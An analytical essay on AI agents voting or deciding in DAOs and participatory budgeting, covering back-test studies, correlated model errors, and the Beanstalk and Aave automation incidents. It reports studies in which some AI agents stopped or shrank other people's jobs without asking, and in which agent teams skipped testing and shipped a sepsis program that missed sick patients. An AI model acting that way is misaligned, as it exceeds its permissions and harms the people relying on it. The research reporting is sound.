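Agreement with past votes does not show whether a decision was good, so Capponi and colleagues also checked whether the price of the DAO's token rose afterwards and whether users deposited more money in the service the DAO runs. In the largest group, proposals with two options and a change, the price rose after 45.9% of the agent's choices and 45.7% of the DAO's, and deposits rose after 51.6% and 51.4%, respectively. The gaps were wider in the smaller groups, with some favoring the agent and others the DAO. On proposals with more than two options and no change, the price rose after 32.0% of the agent's choices and 47.1% of the DAO's.

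These figures don't support the conclusion by Capponi and colleagues that the agent's choices are "economically valid rather than random". Prices rose about half the time, as one would expect if the choices had nothing to do with the price. The agent and the members were also almost bound to get similar results, because they chose the same option in more than nine cases out of ten, and the same price movement then counts for both. Only the cases where they disagreed could show whose choices were better, but the DAO never carried out the agent's choice in those cases, so nobody knows how the market would have reacted to it.

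Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, found a way around this difficulty for shareholder votes at US companies. They trained machine-learning models on past votes to predict how a company's share price would react over three days if a proposal passed and if it failed. The system then recommended the outcome with the higher predicted price reaction. They used only votes that ended close to the threshold. In these votes, the outcome surprises the market, and passing or failing is largely a matter of luck, so proposals that just passed are comparable with those that just failed.

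On votes from 2020 to 2024, which were not used in training, shareholders' decisions matched the system's recommendations only 53% of the time. Judged by agreement with past votes, the system would barely beat a coin toss. Yet returns were about one percentage point higher when shareholders had decided as it recommended, and those companies' sales and profitability grew faster over the following year. Recommendations by ISS, the largest firm advising shareholders on how to vote, matched the system's in just 28% of cases.

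This is evidence that a system's recommendations can differ from the vote and still be right, but it doesn't transfer directly to DAOs. Bakker and colleagues' system analyzed data about companies and proposals and didn't use a language model to read arguments. Its only goal was to increase the value of the company. They present its recommendations as a benchmark for value, not as voting instructions, because shareholders may care about other things. A DAO that funds public goods would first have to agree on what counts as a good result.

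### Why outcomes are easy to predict

Most DAO votes end in approval. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) covers 127,281 proposals on Snapshot from October 2020 to November 2023. Among the proposals that OpenAI's GPT-4o could label, an approving option won 40,070 times and a rejecting option 5,376 times. Always choosing "approve" would have been right on 88% of those votes. Capponi and colleagues used a different sample and don't report how well a rule like this would do on it, but the tendency to approve probably explains most of DAO-AI's 92.5%.

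DAO-AI's table by type may allow a closer estimate, depending on what "change" means. According to a note under the table, the label describes what the proposal asks for, but the heading of a related table suggests that it marks which way the decision went. If it marks the decision, always choosing change would have matched 86.1% of outcomes, and the agent would have done about six points better. It would also have recognised 64% of the two-option proposals that the DAOs rejected. That would be a much better result than any model achieved on PowerDAO.

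The lopsided results do not show that members agree. Balietti and colleagues found that the option the proposer votes for receives a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. In votes where the proposer and others took part, about a third of this advantage came from the proposer's own tokens and the rest from other voters, who may have trusted the proposer or followed a vote they could see. Proposers may also know beforehand what will pass. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

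Much of the selection also happens before the vote, as authors discuss their ideas in forums, run informal polls, and revise or drop whatever seems likely to fail. A back-test covers only the proposals that survive, so it tests agents on the last and easiest stage of the decision. Their authors also expected people to read them. If authors knew that only an agent would decide, they might skip the forum and submit far more proposals, including many they would have been embarrassed to show to members. A back-test on past votes can't show how an agent would handle those proposals.

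In *Intelligent Decentralized Governance*, Chen, Hsu and Tsai (2025) had a language model recommend votes on 65 proposals from KlimaDAO, an organisation that deals in carbon credits. The model's recommendation matched the members' decision on 63 of them (97%). KlimaDAO's proposals reach a formal vote only after a supportive forum discussion and an informal poll, and the paper does not report how many of the 65 passed, so we cannot tell whether the model did better than a rule of approving everything. The model was also given the result of the previous vote and told to reconsider its last recommendation accordingly, so it repeatedly received information about how KlimaDAO's members tend to vote.

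Chen and colleagues also checked the model's 65 explanations and found that 21 contained a wrong figure, a misused term or a contradiction. Only two recommendations differed from the vote's outcome, so at least 19 of the faulty explanations accompanied recommendations that matched it. Most of the errors were small, such as 11.5 million in place of 11.25 million, and Chen and colleagues say the errors did not alter the overall judgement. They still advise DAOs to have a person check explanations before publishing them. A member reading a recommendation can disregard an error that small, but an agent that made one when setting a payment would send the wrong amount.

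The claim that AI recommendations could raise turnout by 40% comes from the same study. Chen and colleagues calculated this figure by assuming that 60% of lapsed voters would return if they received clear explanations. They did not run an experiment with members. If 50% returned, the gain would be 33.3%, and if 70% returned, it would be 46.7%.

### What agreement can and cannot show

Even a perfect score would show only that an agent repeats members' decisions, including their mistakes. An agent that matched every vote in Compound's history would have approved Humpy's 2024 proposal to move part of the reserves, and the back-test would have counted that as correct.

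A mismatch, on the other hand, may count in the agent's favor. In DAO-AI's 156 close votes, the option the agent chose had the support of 66.8% of voters on average but only 45.3% of the voting power. When large holders and the majority of voters disagreed, the agent tended to side with the majority. Anyone who thinks large holders have too much influence would consider some of those mismatches improvements. The outcome of a token-weighted vote is therefore a doubtful standard for judging a system meant to fix the problems with token-weighted voting.

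A model may also have learned the outcome of a vote in training, since Snapshot's results, forum threads and news reports about major votes are public. Hiding the tally doesn't remove what a model has memorised, and Capponi and colleagues do not report a separate test on votes held after gpt-4o-mini's training data ends. Memory seems less likely to be a problem in the PowerDAO test, if only because the models agreed with that DAO so little. The cleanest solution would be to record an agent's decisions before each new vote opens and compare them with the results afterwards. This takes longer but rules out both memory and leaked results.

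Agreement also depends on how researchers word the instructions. The blog post *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* reports a small test of Anthropic's Sonnet 4 on 35 shareholder proposals. Its author, a political scientist, wrote ISS's principles into the instructions, and the model's choices matched ISS's recommendations on more than 90% of the proposals. Small changes in wording, such as stressing "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value", had a noticeable effect. A researcher who tries several wordings and reports the best result will therefore overstate how well the agent would do on new proposals, unless the final test uses votes that weren't used to choose the wording.

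All these language models are old by the standards of December 2026. OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in July 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a back-test of DAO votes with a leading model from 2026. Current models would probably misread fewer figures and understand technical proposals better. It is less certain that they would agree with members more often, since the more capable models agreed less on PowerDAO. A stronger model might disagree because it found faults that voters missed, or just because it was stricter, and counting matches would not show which.

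### Whether routine votes can be automated

Supporters can draw the more modest conclusion from DAO-AI that a DAO could let agents settle routine matters with no human review. People could then focus on controversial decisions, which agents may not be ready to make. Most decisions aren't controversial. Close votes made up less than 5% of the sample, and on the rest the agent matched the outcome about 94% of the time.

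To do this, a DAO would have to recognise a routine proposal in advance. Capponi and colleagues identified the close votes from the final tally, which doesn't exist if no members vote. A DAO could use other signs, such as the sum requested or the agent's confidence. Jansen and Verdot suggest confidence thresholds for future research, but neither they nor Capponi and colleagues tested any.

The agent differed from the DAOs on roughly 255 proposals. About 71 of those votes were close, but in the other 184 or so the winning option had a comfortable majority. About three-quarters of the mismatches came from proposals labelled "no change", which made up only 14% of the sample. If that label means the DAO decided against a change, the agent matched members very reliably when they approved a proposal but much less reliably when they rejected one.

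For a treasury, the ability to stop bad proposals matters more than the overall match rate. Suppose a DAO receives 100 routine requests for $10,000 each and one malicious request for its entire treasury of $20 million. An agent that approves all 101 is right 99% of the time but loses the treasury. None of the three DAO back-tests weights mismatches by the money at stake.

A DAO could automate more cautiously by letting the model's approvals take effect and sending everything else to a vote. In the PowerDAO sample, members had approved 24 of the 27 proposals that GPT-5 approved, or 89%, compared with 69% of all proposals. Under this rule, members would have voted on 75 proposals instead of 102, but three proposals that they had rejected would have passed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those three would have done, and 27 cases are too few to show how often such errors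 would occur.

Any such scheme should also have to outperform a simpler one that uses no AI. In the simpler scheme, a routine proposal passes after a set number of days unless a member objects, which triggers a full vote. If nearly all routine proposals deserve to pass, this saves almost as much of the members' time as using an agent would. An agent would improve on this scheme by catching bad proposals that no member had noticed, but a back-test that treats the members' own votes as the right answers cannot measure that.

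## Participatory budgeting: AI agents voting in place of people

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside public money and lets residents decide how to spend it. Residents propose projects, such as a playground or a bicycle lane, then vote on them, and the city funds the winners until the money runs out. Many cities around the world do this, according to *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026).

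Participatory budgeting votes allow a test that was not possible in the DAO back-tests, because some budgeting datasets link each person's ballot to a survey of their views. Researchers can build an agent from the survey, let it vote, and compare its ballot with the person's. They can then count all the agents' ballots to see whether the same projects win.

### Student voters in Zurich

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. In an online experiment, 180 university students had voted on which of 24 possible projects in Zurich to fund with 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers gave the same instructions and project list to 180 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 running on LLaMA-2, both models from 2023. In the main version, every voter chose exactly five projects.

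The similarity score for two ballots is the number of projects on both divided by the number on either, so identical ballots score 1. Agents given no information about their student scored 0.18 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with LLaMA-2. Picking five projects at random would score about 0.13. Giving the agents a persona, a short description of the student's district, interests and attitude to cost, raised the scores to 0.30 and 0.21. A score of 0.30 means that agent and student shared a little over two projects out of five.

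The personas also made the agents' votes more self-interested than the students'. The students gave only about half their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, while GPT-4 agents with personas gave a larger share. A profile lists what a person wants for themselves, so an agent that follows it closely may leave out that person's concern for others.

Ballot design affected the agents more than it did people. Yang and colleagues compared the overall project rankings under four ballot formats, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement across the formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Reversing the order of the project list completely reshuffled LLaMA-2's ranking. Changing the projects' ID numbers lifted some from the bottom of GPT-4's ranking, so whoever numbers the list could influence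 the result.

The agents' ballots were also less varied than the students'. When students could approve as many projects as they liked, some approved two and others all 24, while GPT-4's agents mostly chose around five. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made GPT-4's ballots much more varied. But because this variety comes from chance, it makes the agents as a group look more like the students without bringing any agent's votes closer to those of the student it represents.

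### A voting rule that tolerates wrong ballots

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, asked whether agents could vote on behalf of residents who would otherwise not vote. Their main data come from City Idea, a 2023 campaign in Aarau, Switzerland, in which 1,703 residents each distributed ten points over at least three of 33 projects. Agents running on six language models voted in place of the 505 voters who had also answered surveys about themselves. The study also included a simpler five-project ballot and three US presidential elections for comparison, bringing the total to 363 emulated elections.

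The AI agents matched 84.5% of individual choices in the US elections, which had only two candidates. On Aarau's real ballot, they reproduced an average of 5.7% of a voter's preferences between pairs of projects. The winning projects matched far better than the individual ballots did, by a margin that depended on the rule for counting votes.

Most cities use the greedy rule, which funds the most popular project, then the next most popular that the city can still afford, and so on. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares.

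Ten voters, for example, might have a budget of 10,000 francs. Six want a sports field that costs all 10,000, and five of those six also want bicycle racks for 3,000. The other four want a garden for 3,000. The greedy rule funds only the field. Under equal shares, each voter has 1,000 francs, so the field's six supporters cannot afford it, but the racks and the garden both win.

Now suppose agents vote for all ten people and get two wrong, voting only for the garden on behalf of the sixth field supporter and one of the five who also wanted racks. The greedy rule now funds the garden and the racks instead of the field. Equal shares still funds the garden and the racks.

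Majumdar and colleagues found the same pattern. The agents' winners matched the human voters' winners 69.9% of the time on average under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, which was 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Part of this advantage arises because equal shares funds more projects, and cheaper ones. When they compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

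The finding is useful, but it is stronger evidence about the voting rule than about the agents. In Aarau, the equal shares rule would have kept 84% of the winners even if 80% of the voters had stayed at home. A result that depends so little on who votes will also change little when many ballots are wrong. Comparing the agents' results with those from random ballots would show how much of the match is due to the agents. The task also didn't require a language model, since a conventional neural network trained on the same survey answers did slightly better.

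The results look more encouraging for likely abstainers. Majumdar and colleagues removed the ballots of people with low political engagement, low trust or weak digital skills and let agents vote for them. This restored more of the original result than replacing randomly chosen voters did. The gain was up to 50% higher in the best case, where agents voted for 94 of 126 people with low engagement. However, the comparison required real ballots, so these "abstainers" had all voted, and they had also answered surveys. People who really abstain may be harder to predict.

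A DAO that decides on one proposal at a time cannot use the method of equal shares. It would have to collect requests and vote on them together in funding rounds.

### How well an agent can know one person

The agents in Aarau had no information about their voters beyond survey answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents scored 85% on a large social survey, against about 70% for agents given only a person's demographic details. The 85% measures the agents' accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers when they retake the survey two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent with this score gets about 68% right.

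In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) gave each agent one person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put the agents and the people through 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the agent's answer and the person's, with distance measured as a share of the answer scale. The correlation indicates whether the agents can predict which people will give higher answers than others.

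| What the agent knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers reach. The hundreds of extra questions made an agent barely more accurate than one that knew only demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, which matters more in a vote because members need an agent that can tell supporters from opponents, but a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, and none of the newer models they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did better overall.

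On average, the agents' answers were closer to those the same model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they represented. The agents also shared some leanings, such as being more willing than those people to pay taxes for better healthcare and more supportive of government regulation of fees. In a budget vote, shared leanings like these would change how the money was allocated. The agents were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or less moderate political views, so an assembly of such agents would represent these groups less well.

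Training a model on people's policy choices seems to help it predict their preferences. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), models trained this way correctly predicted which of two policies a person preferred 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But accuracy varied from citizen to citizen.

Supporters can answer that copying a person's vote is the wrong goal, because people sometimes vote against their own views. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) partly supports this. Gemini 3 Flash received the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters and recommended a party to each. For a slim majority, the recommended party matched their stated preferences better than the party they had supported. In just over 10% of cases, the recommendation risked a worse match. These results are a good argument for AI advice, which a voter can reject. But an agent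 with the final vote would have to overrule the person it represents on the assumption that it understands their interests better than they do.

### Errors that do not cancel out

Individual mistakes would matter less if they cancelled out, as when one agent wrongly votes Yes on behalf of one member and another wrongly votes No on behalf of someone else. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) tested whether this happens in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict the votes of thousands of Americans in three presidential elections.

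For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was only 3 points off. The errors within groups were much larger. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share was about 11 points too low among men and about 13 points too high among Native Americans, a group of only 89 people. Across the three elections, its predicted gap between men and women was about three times as wide as the actual gap.

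Asking Claude again did not help, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made the results worse, roughly doubling the error for Native Americans to 26 points. Removing some details from the voter's profile did help. Without gender, Claude's largest error for a gender group fell by 42%, and without education, its largest error for an education group fell by 64%. Leaving out race had the opposite effect, so a DAO would have to test each item in a profile against members' real votes.

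These results limit what one can conclude from the Aarau study. Qi and colleagues point out that random errors average out over many ballots, but a model's error about a whole group remains in the total.

### Why ten agents are not ten opinions

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose n agents judge the same question, each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's mistake says nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the agents' average is then

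σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the agents were independent, the variance would be σ² / n. The effective number of agents, n_eff, is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable. Setting σ² / n_eff equal to the variance above gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ten agents and a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, n_eff is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding agents hardly helps because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, so even 10,000 agents at the same correlation would have an n_eff below 1.7.

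AI models' errors are highly correlated, even between models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

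People also make shared mistakes, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task.

Giving each agent different instructions does little to make their errors less alike. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, to check product labels. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt for the same model added little. Together, the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, though they still outperformed any individual judge. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

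The formula applies to errors, not votes, because agents should vote alike when their members want the same thing. The danger is that agents will depart from their members' wishes in the same direction, as Claude did with men. No one could tell from the tally alone whether a unanimous vote by agents on one model reflected a real consensus or one repeated mistake.

Identical agents can also fail by all making the same choice when they should split up. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and had to spread their requests well to complete eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 5.1 jobs on average when all nine agents also saw the same number, and 7.3 when each saw a different number. The numbers contained no useful information about the jobs, but different numbers gave the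 agents a way to behave differently from one another.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

If ten agents are worth 1.6 opinions, an organisation might do just as well with a single agent that hears all the members. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for a limited resource. Either a single coordinator served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could usually message one another.

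In the scenario closest to budgeting, four to sixteen researchers shared too little computing time to run all their jobs. The agents had to work out from the researchers' messages which jobs mattered most. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Without messages, separate agents achieved almost nothing.

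Much of the loss came from inaction. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, several times per run.

In another setting, agents assembled a group order or booking, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before reading the message. When the platform blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 got 73% of previously failed runs right, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this block. A smart contract could similarly reject votes from any agent that had not opened the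 objections to a proposal.

These results apply mainly to agents that negotiate. Agents that only cast ballots don't have to coordinate, because a program counts the votes. The score in the computing scenarios measures total value, so a coordinator could score well while neglecting somebody whose jobs were worth little. In a DAO, whoever told the coordinator how to weigh members against each other would have even more power than whoever wrote a stakeholder profile.

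Paliskara and colleagues tested a possible compromise in which each researcher kept a personal agent and a lead agent directed the others. When the lead agent had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

### When every agent leaves safety to the others

Teams of agents can do worse than one agent even when they all share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Either one agent did all the work,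 or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but small for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An organisation therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or one kind of task.

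Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program, noticed that it would miss sick patients, or tried to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, a single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than a team's, but the difference shrank to 4 points after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing. The same behaviour appeared in the recommender task but explained less of the gap there.

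Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The failure of mutual review matters to anyone hoping to replace human review with AI review. The best remedy combined two changes: making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any agent's work, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In the sepsis task, this combination raised the team's safety score by 32 points.

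The experiments used only Claude models and did not involve voting, but a DAO whose agents each represent one group has a similar division of labour. The developers' agent judges whether a grant helps developers, the users' agent judges whether it helps users, and no agent is responsible for checking whether the treasury can afford all the grants approved that month. A DAO could give that job to an additional agent, along with the power to stop payments. The safety lead in the experiments ran on the same model as its teammates, so a clear assignment may be enough for this agent to do the job without a better model.

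## Beanstalk and Aave: decisions that take effect without a human check

The argument from speed depends on the premise that human checks stop few mistakes. Two financial DAOs, Beanstalk and Aave, have let some decisions take effect without one, so their losses give an idea of how much a check would have saved. At Beanstalk, token holders voted and a smart contract carried out the result at once. At Aave, conventional software changed lending rules within limits that members had approved. Neither case involved a language model making the decisions.

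### How a borrowed majority emptied Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a digital currency, the Bean, and tried to hold its price at one dollar. People who deposited assets received voting power. An emergency rule let a proposal take effect as soon as two-thirds of the voting power backed it and 24 hours had passed since its submission. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the rule was meant to let Beanstalk repair its code or adjust its settings quickly when markets were volatile.

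On 16 April 2022 two proposals appeared that seemed to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. They were the first on-chain proposals that the development team hadn't known about in advance. The founders later told a Beanstalk town hall that they had looked at the proposals, found them a bit weird and not thought much more about them.

The next day the proposer took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction, or the whole transaction fails. Depositing the borrowed money gave the proposer more than two-thirds of the votes. The proposer then used the emergency rule to carry out the proposal, which sent them Beanstalk's assets.

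In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. The damage figure includes Beans, which lost 90% of their value straight after the attack. The profit figure is close to the $77 million in non-Bean assets that the development team, Beanstalk Farms, reported stolen from users in its statement *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022).

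### What a wait after the vote would have changed

Beanstalk's 24-hour waiting period came at the wrong point. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* explains that it had already passed when a two-thirds majority suddenly appeared. During the wait, people could see only two odd donations. The majority was the alarming event, and the payment followed it immediately.

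Even a short wait after the vote would have defeated this attack without anyone stepping in. The auditing firm Omniscia, quoted by Blockworks, found that the attacker relied on the malicious proposal to release the borrowed funds. If the proposal had taken effect an hour later, the attacker could not have repaid the loan in time and the transaction would have failed.

A delay between the vote and its execution would also have given people a chance to act. The team shut off voting and paused Beanstalk after the theft, and could have done so beforehand with a day's notice of the vote's result.

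A waiting period does less to stop someone who buys the tokens and can afford to hold them for a week, because a person then has to cancel the proposal. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to push through a malicious proposal. Five failed, each because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. One of the five that succeeded was against Yuan Finance, where someone had a veto but didn't use it.

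Compound had nobody who could cancel proposals in 2024, when Humpy's proposal passed on the third attempt. More than four-fifths of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, too late for opponents to respond. Compound's members have since appointed someone with that power.

Ten attacks are a small sample, but they are fairly direct evidence against the idea that checks stop few serious mistakes. They also show the risk of a veto. At Venus, another lending service, the veto holder blocked a takeover of the treasury that a majority of votes had supported. The same power could block a proposal that members actually want.

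Many DAOs still go without these protections. Pahari and colleagues examined 48 large DAOs, 24 of which vote on the blockchain. Nine of these carry out a proposal as soon as it passes. The others wait between one and three days, which also gives users who dislike a decision time to withdraw their money. In seven DAOs, including Gitcoin, an attacker could buy votes, cast them at the last minute and face no outside veto.

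Replacing Beanstalk's voters with AI agents would not have stopped the attack, since the attacker would have outvoted them too with the borrowed tokens. After the attack, Beanstalk began requiring several people to sign from a shared wallet before the result of a vote is executed.

### Why Aave automated its lending rules

Aave is a better test of the case for speed because its decisions can be urgent. A DAO governs Aave, a lending service where depositors earn interest on their crypto and borrowers put up collateral worth more than their loans. The DAO decides how interest rates respond to demand and how much of each asset people may deposit or borrow.

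Aave DAO's *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* describes the danger that a few very large depositors will withdraw suddenly. Borrowers then hold nearly all the remaining funds, and other depositors cannot withdraw until somebody repays. A higher interest rate encourages borrowers to repay, so voting on the increase leaves depositors waiting longer for their money. Votes take days; in November 2025, for example, a preliminary vote on one technical change ran for three days, and a binding vote still had to follow.

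A year earlier, the DAO had begun letting a contractor, Chaos Labs, automate such changes. Unchained's *Aave Is Using New Oracles by Chaos Labs* reports that members voted overwhelmingly for a first trial on 15 November 2024, covering interest rates for a form of ether in one market. Chaos Labs' software monitored the markets, ran simulations and published a new value. A smart contract then checked the value against fixed limits and applied it. By May 2025, according to Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025), the software had made 140 changes to lending limits on three blockchains, in markets with more than $3.5 billion in deposits.

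The software's limits were tighter than those for people doing the same job. For example, it could raise a lending limit by at most 30%, whereas Aave's human risk managers could double it. A later version, described in Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents*, let each program make only one kind of change and could enforce a minimum time between changes. These programs are called Risk Agents, but they are small smart contracts that follow fixed rules, not AI agents.

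The DAO can vote to withdraw any program's permission, and the human risk managers can correct a value by hand, but both remedies come after a change has taken effect. No one had to look at a change beforehand, so the software made final decisions within its limits.

### Aave's record, and the wrong update of March 2026

Chaos Labs counts thousands of updates that went through without incident. LlamaRisk, a second firm that the DAO pays to assess risk, found that the automation had a serious fault during the kind of emergency that had justified it. In February 2026 borrowers twice took out nearly all the ether deposited in Aave's main market, and the share on loan reached 95.42% and then 99.85%. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) reports that the software first lowered the setting that makes interest rates climb in a shortage, when it should have raised it, and then went days without updating it.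 The setting stayed below its published minimum for more than 125 hours, longer than a three-day vote, so automation did not guarantee a faster response.

A costlier mistake followed on 10 March, involving wstETH, a token that represents ether earning interest and so becomes worth slightly more ether each week. Aave caps the exchange rate it accepts for wstETH to prevent anyone from inflating the price and borrowing more than the collateral is worth. It calculates the cap by taking an earlier exchange rate and adding an allowance for growth since then.

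A new program was making its first update to this ceiling, and the stored exchange rate was more than a year old. According to *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs' account of the incident, the program tried to replace the old figure of 1.1572 ether with 1.2282, the correct rate for seven days earlier. That 6.1% increase exceeded the smart contract's limit of 3% every three days, so the figure rose only to 1.1919. The date had no such limit, so the program set it to seven days earlier. Aave therefore added a week's growth to a figure that was too low and arrived at a ceiling of 1.1939, about 2.85% below the market rate.

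Borrowers' collateral now appeared to be worth 2.85% less than it actually was. This triggered liquidation for 34 accounts, a process in which outsiders repay part of a loan and take collateral at a discount. The liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million.

The borrowers lost much less than $26 million because the liquidations also paid off their debts. TokenLogic, another contractor, put the loss at about 513 ether, or roughly $1 million, in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026), a compensation proposal posted the next day. It asked the DAO to refund the whole amount. Money recovered from firms that had profited from the liquidations, along with Aave's own fees, reduced the treasury's cost to about 317 ether.

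The 3% limit was a safety measure, but it helped cause the loss. It restricted how far one number could move, but no rule required that number to match its date. Members who write limits in advance have to foresee such combinations. A reviewer's job is easier because they can see the finished update and check whether the new ceiling is below the market price.

That check didn't necessarily need a person. LlamaRisk argues in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that simulating the update would have revealed the error beforehand. The firm also asked for the power to co-sign important changes. It had something to gain from a larger role, but its point about the simulation is hard to dispute, and Chaos Labs promised to add a similar check. LlamaRisk noticed the liquidations within minutes, which was fast for a human reviewer but too late to protect the 34 borrowers.

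Chaos Labs explained the error in detail and accepted responsibility when it replied to questions about the *Post-Mortem*. But the proposal left the DAO's treasury to pay the remaining bill. One member supported the refunds but objected that contractors would have no financial reason to be careful if the treasury always paid for their errors.

Chaos Labs left Aave the following month. The Defiant's *Chaos Labs Terminates Aave Engagement Citing Risk Misalignment* describes a dispute over Chaos Labs' budget and whether it should be the sole risk manager. Chaos Labs' automatic updates stopped on 8 April. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* reports that changes after that needed signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that develops Aave. The DAO could switch to manual control quickly because it still had people who knew how to do the work.

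By June LlamaRisk had proposed a new automated system for one type of collateral, according to its *Monthly Community Update* (2026), so it had not concluded that people should always make these changes. Under the plan, the DAO would control all the smart contracts, and the calculations would be on public record.

### When speed is worth the risk

Waiting costs money when a decision is right and saves money when it is wrong. A simple calculation compares the two. Let

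- p be the chance that a decision is wrong or that an attacker is behind it,
- L the loss if such a decision takes effect,
- q the chance that a reviewer stops it during the wait,
- c the cost of delaying a sound decision until the wait is over,
- R the cost of the review.

If the decision takes effect at once, the expected cost is pL. If it waits for review, the expected cost is

p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)c + R.

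The first term is the loss from bad decisions that the reviewer misses, and the second is the cost of holding up good ones. Waiting is cheaper when

pqL > (1 − p)c + R.

The left side is what review saves and the right side is what it costs. The table assumes a wait of one day, a reviewer who stops 80% of bad decisions, and $500 per review. The $1 million and $77 million are roughly what Aave's borrowers and Beanstalk's users lost. The other figures are illustrative, though the 0.05% is one costly error in 2,000 updates, a cautious reading of Chaos Labs' "thousands".

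| Decision | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Cost of a day's delay | Review saves | Review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise interest rates while depositors are rushing to withdraw | 1% | $1 million | $100,000 | $8,000 | $99,500 |
| First price-ceiling update by a new program | 1% | $1 million | $100 | $8,000 | $599 |
| The same update by a program with a long record | 0.05% | $1 million | $100 | $400 | $600 |
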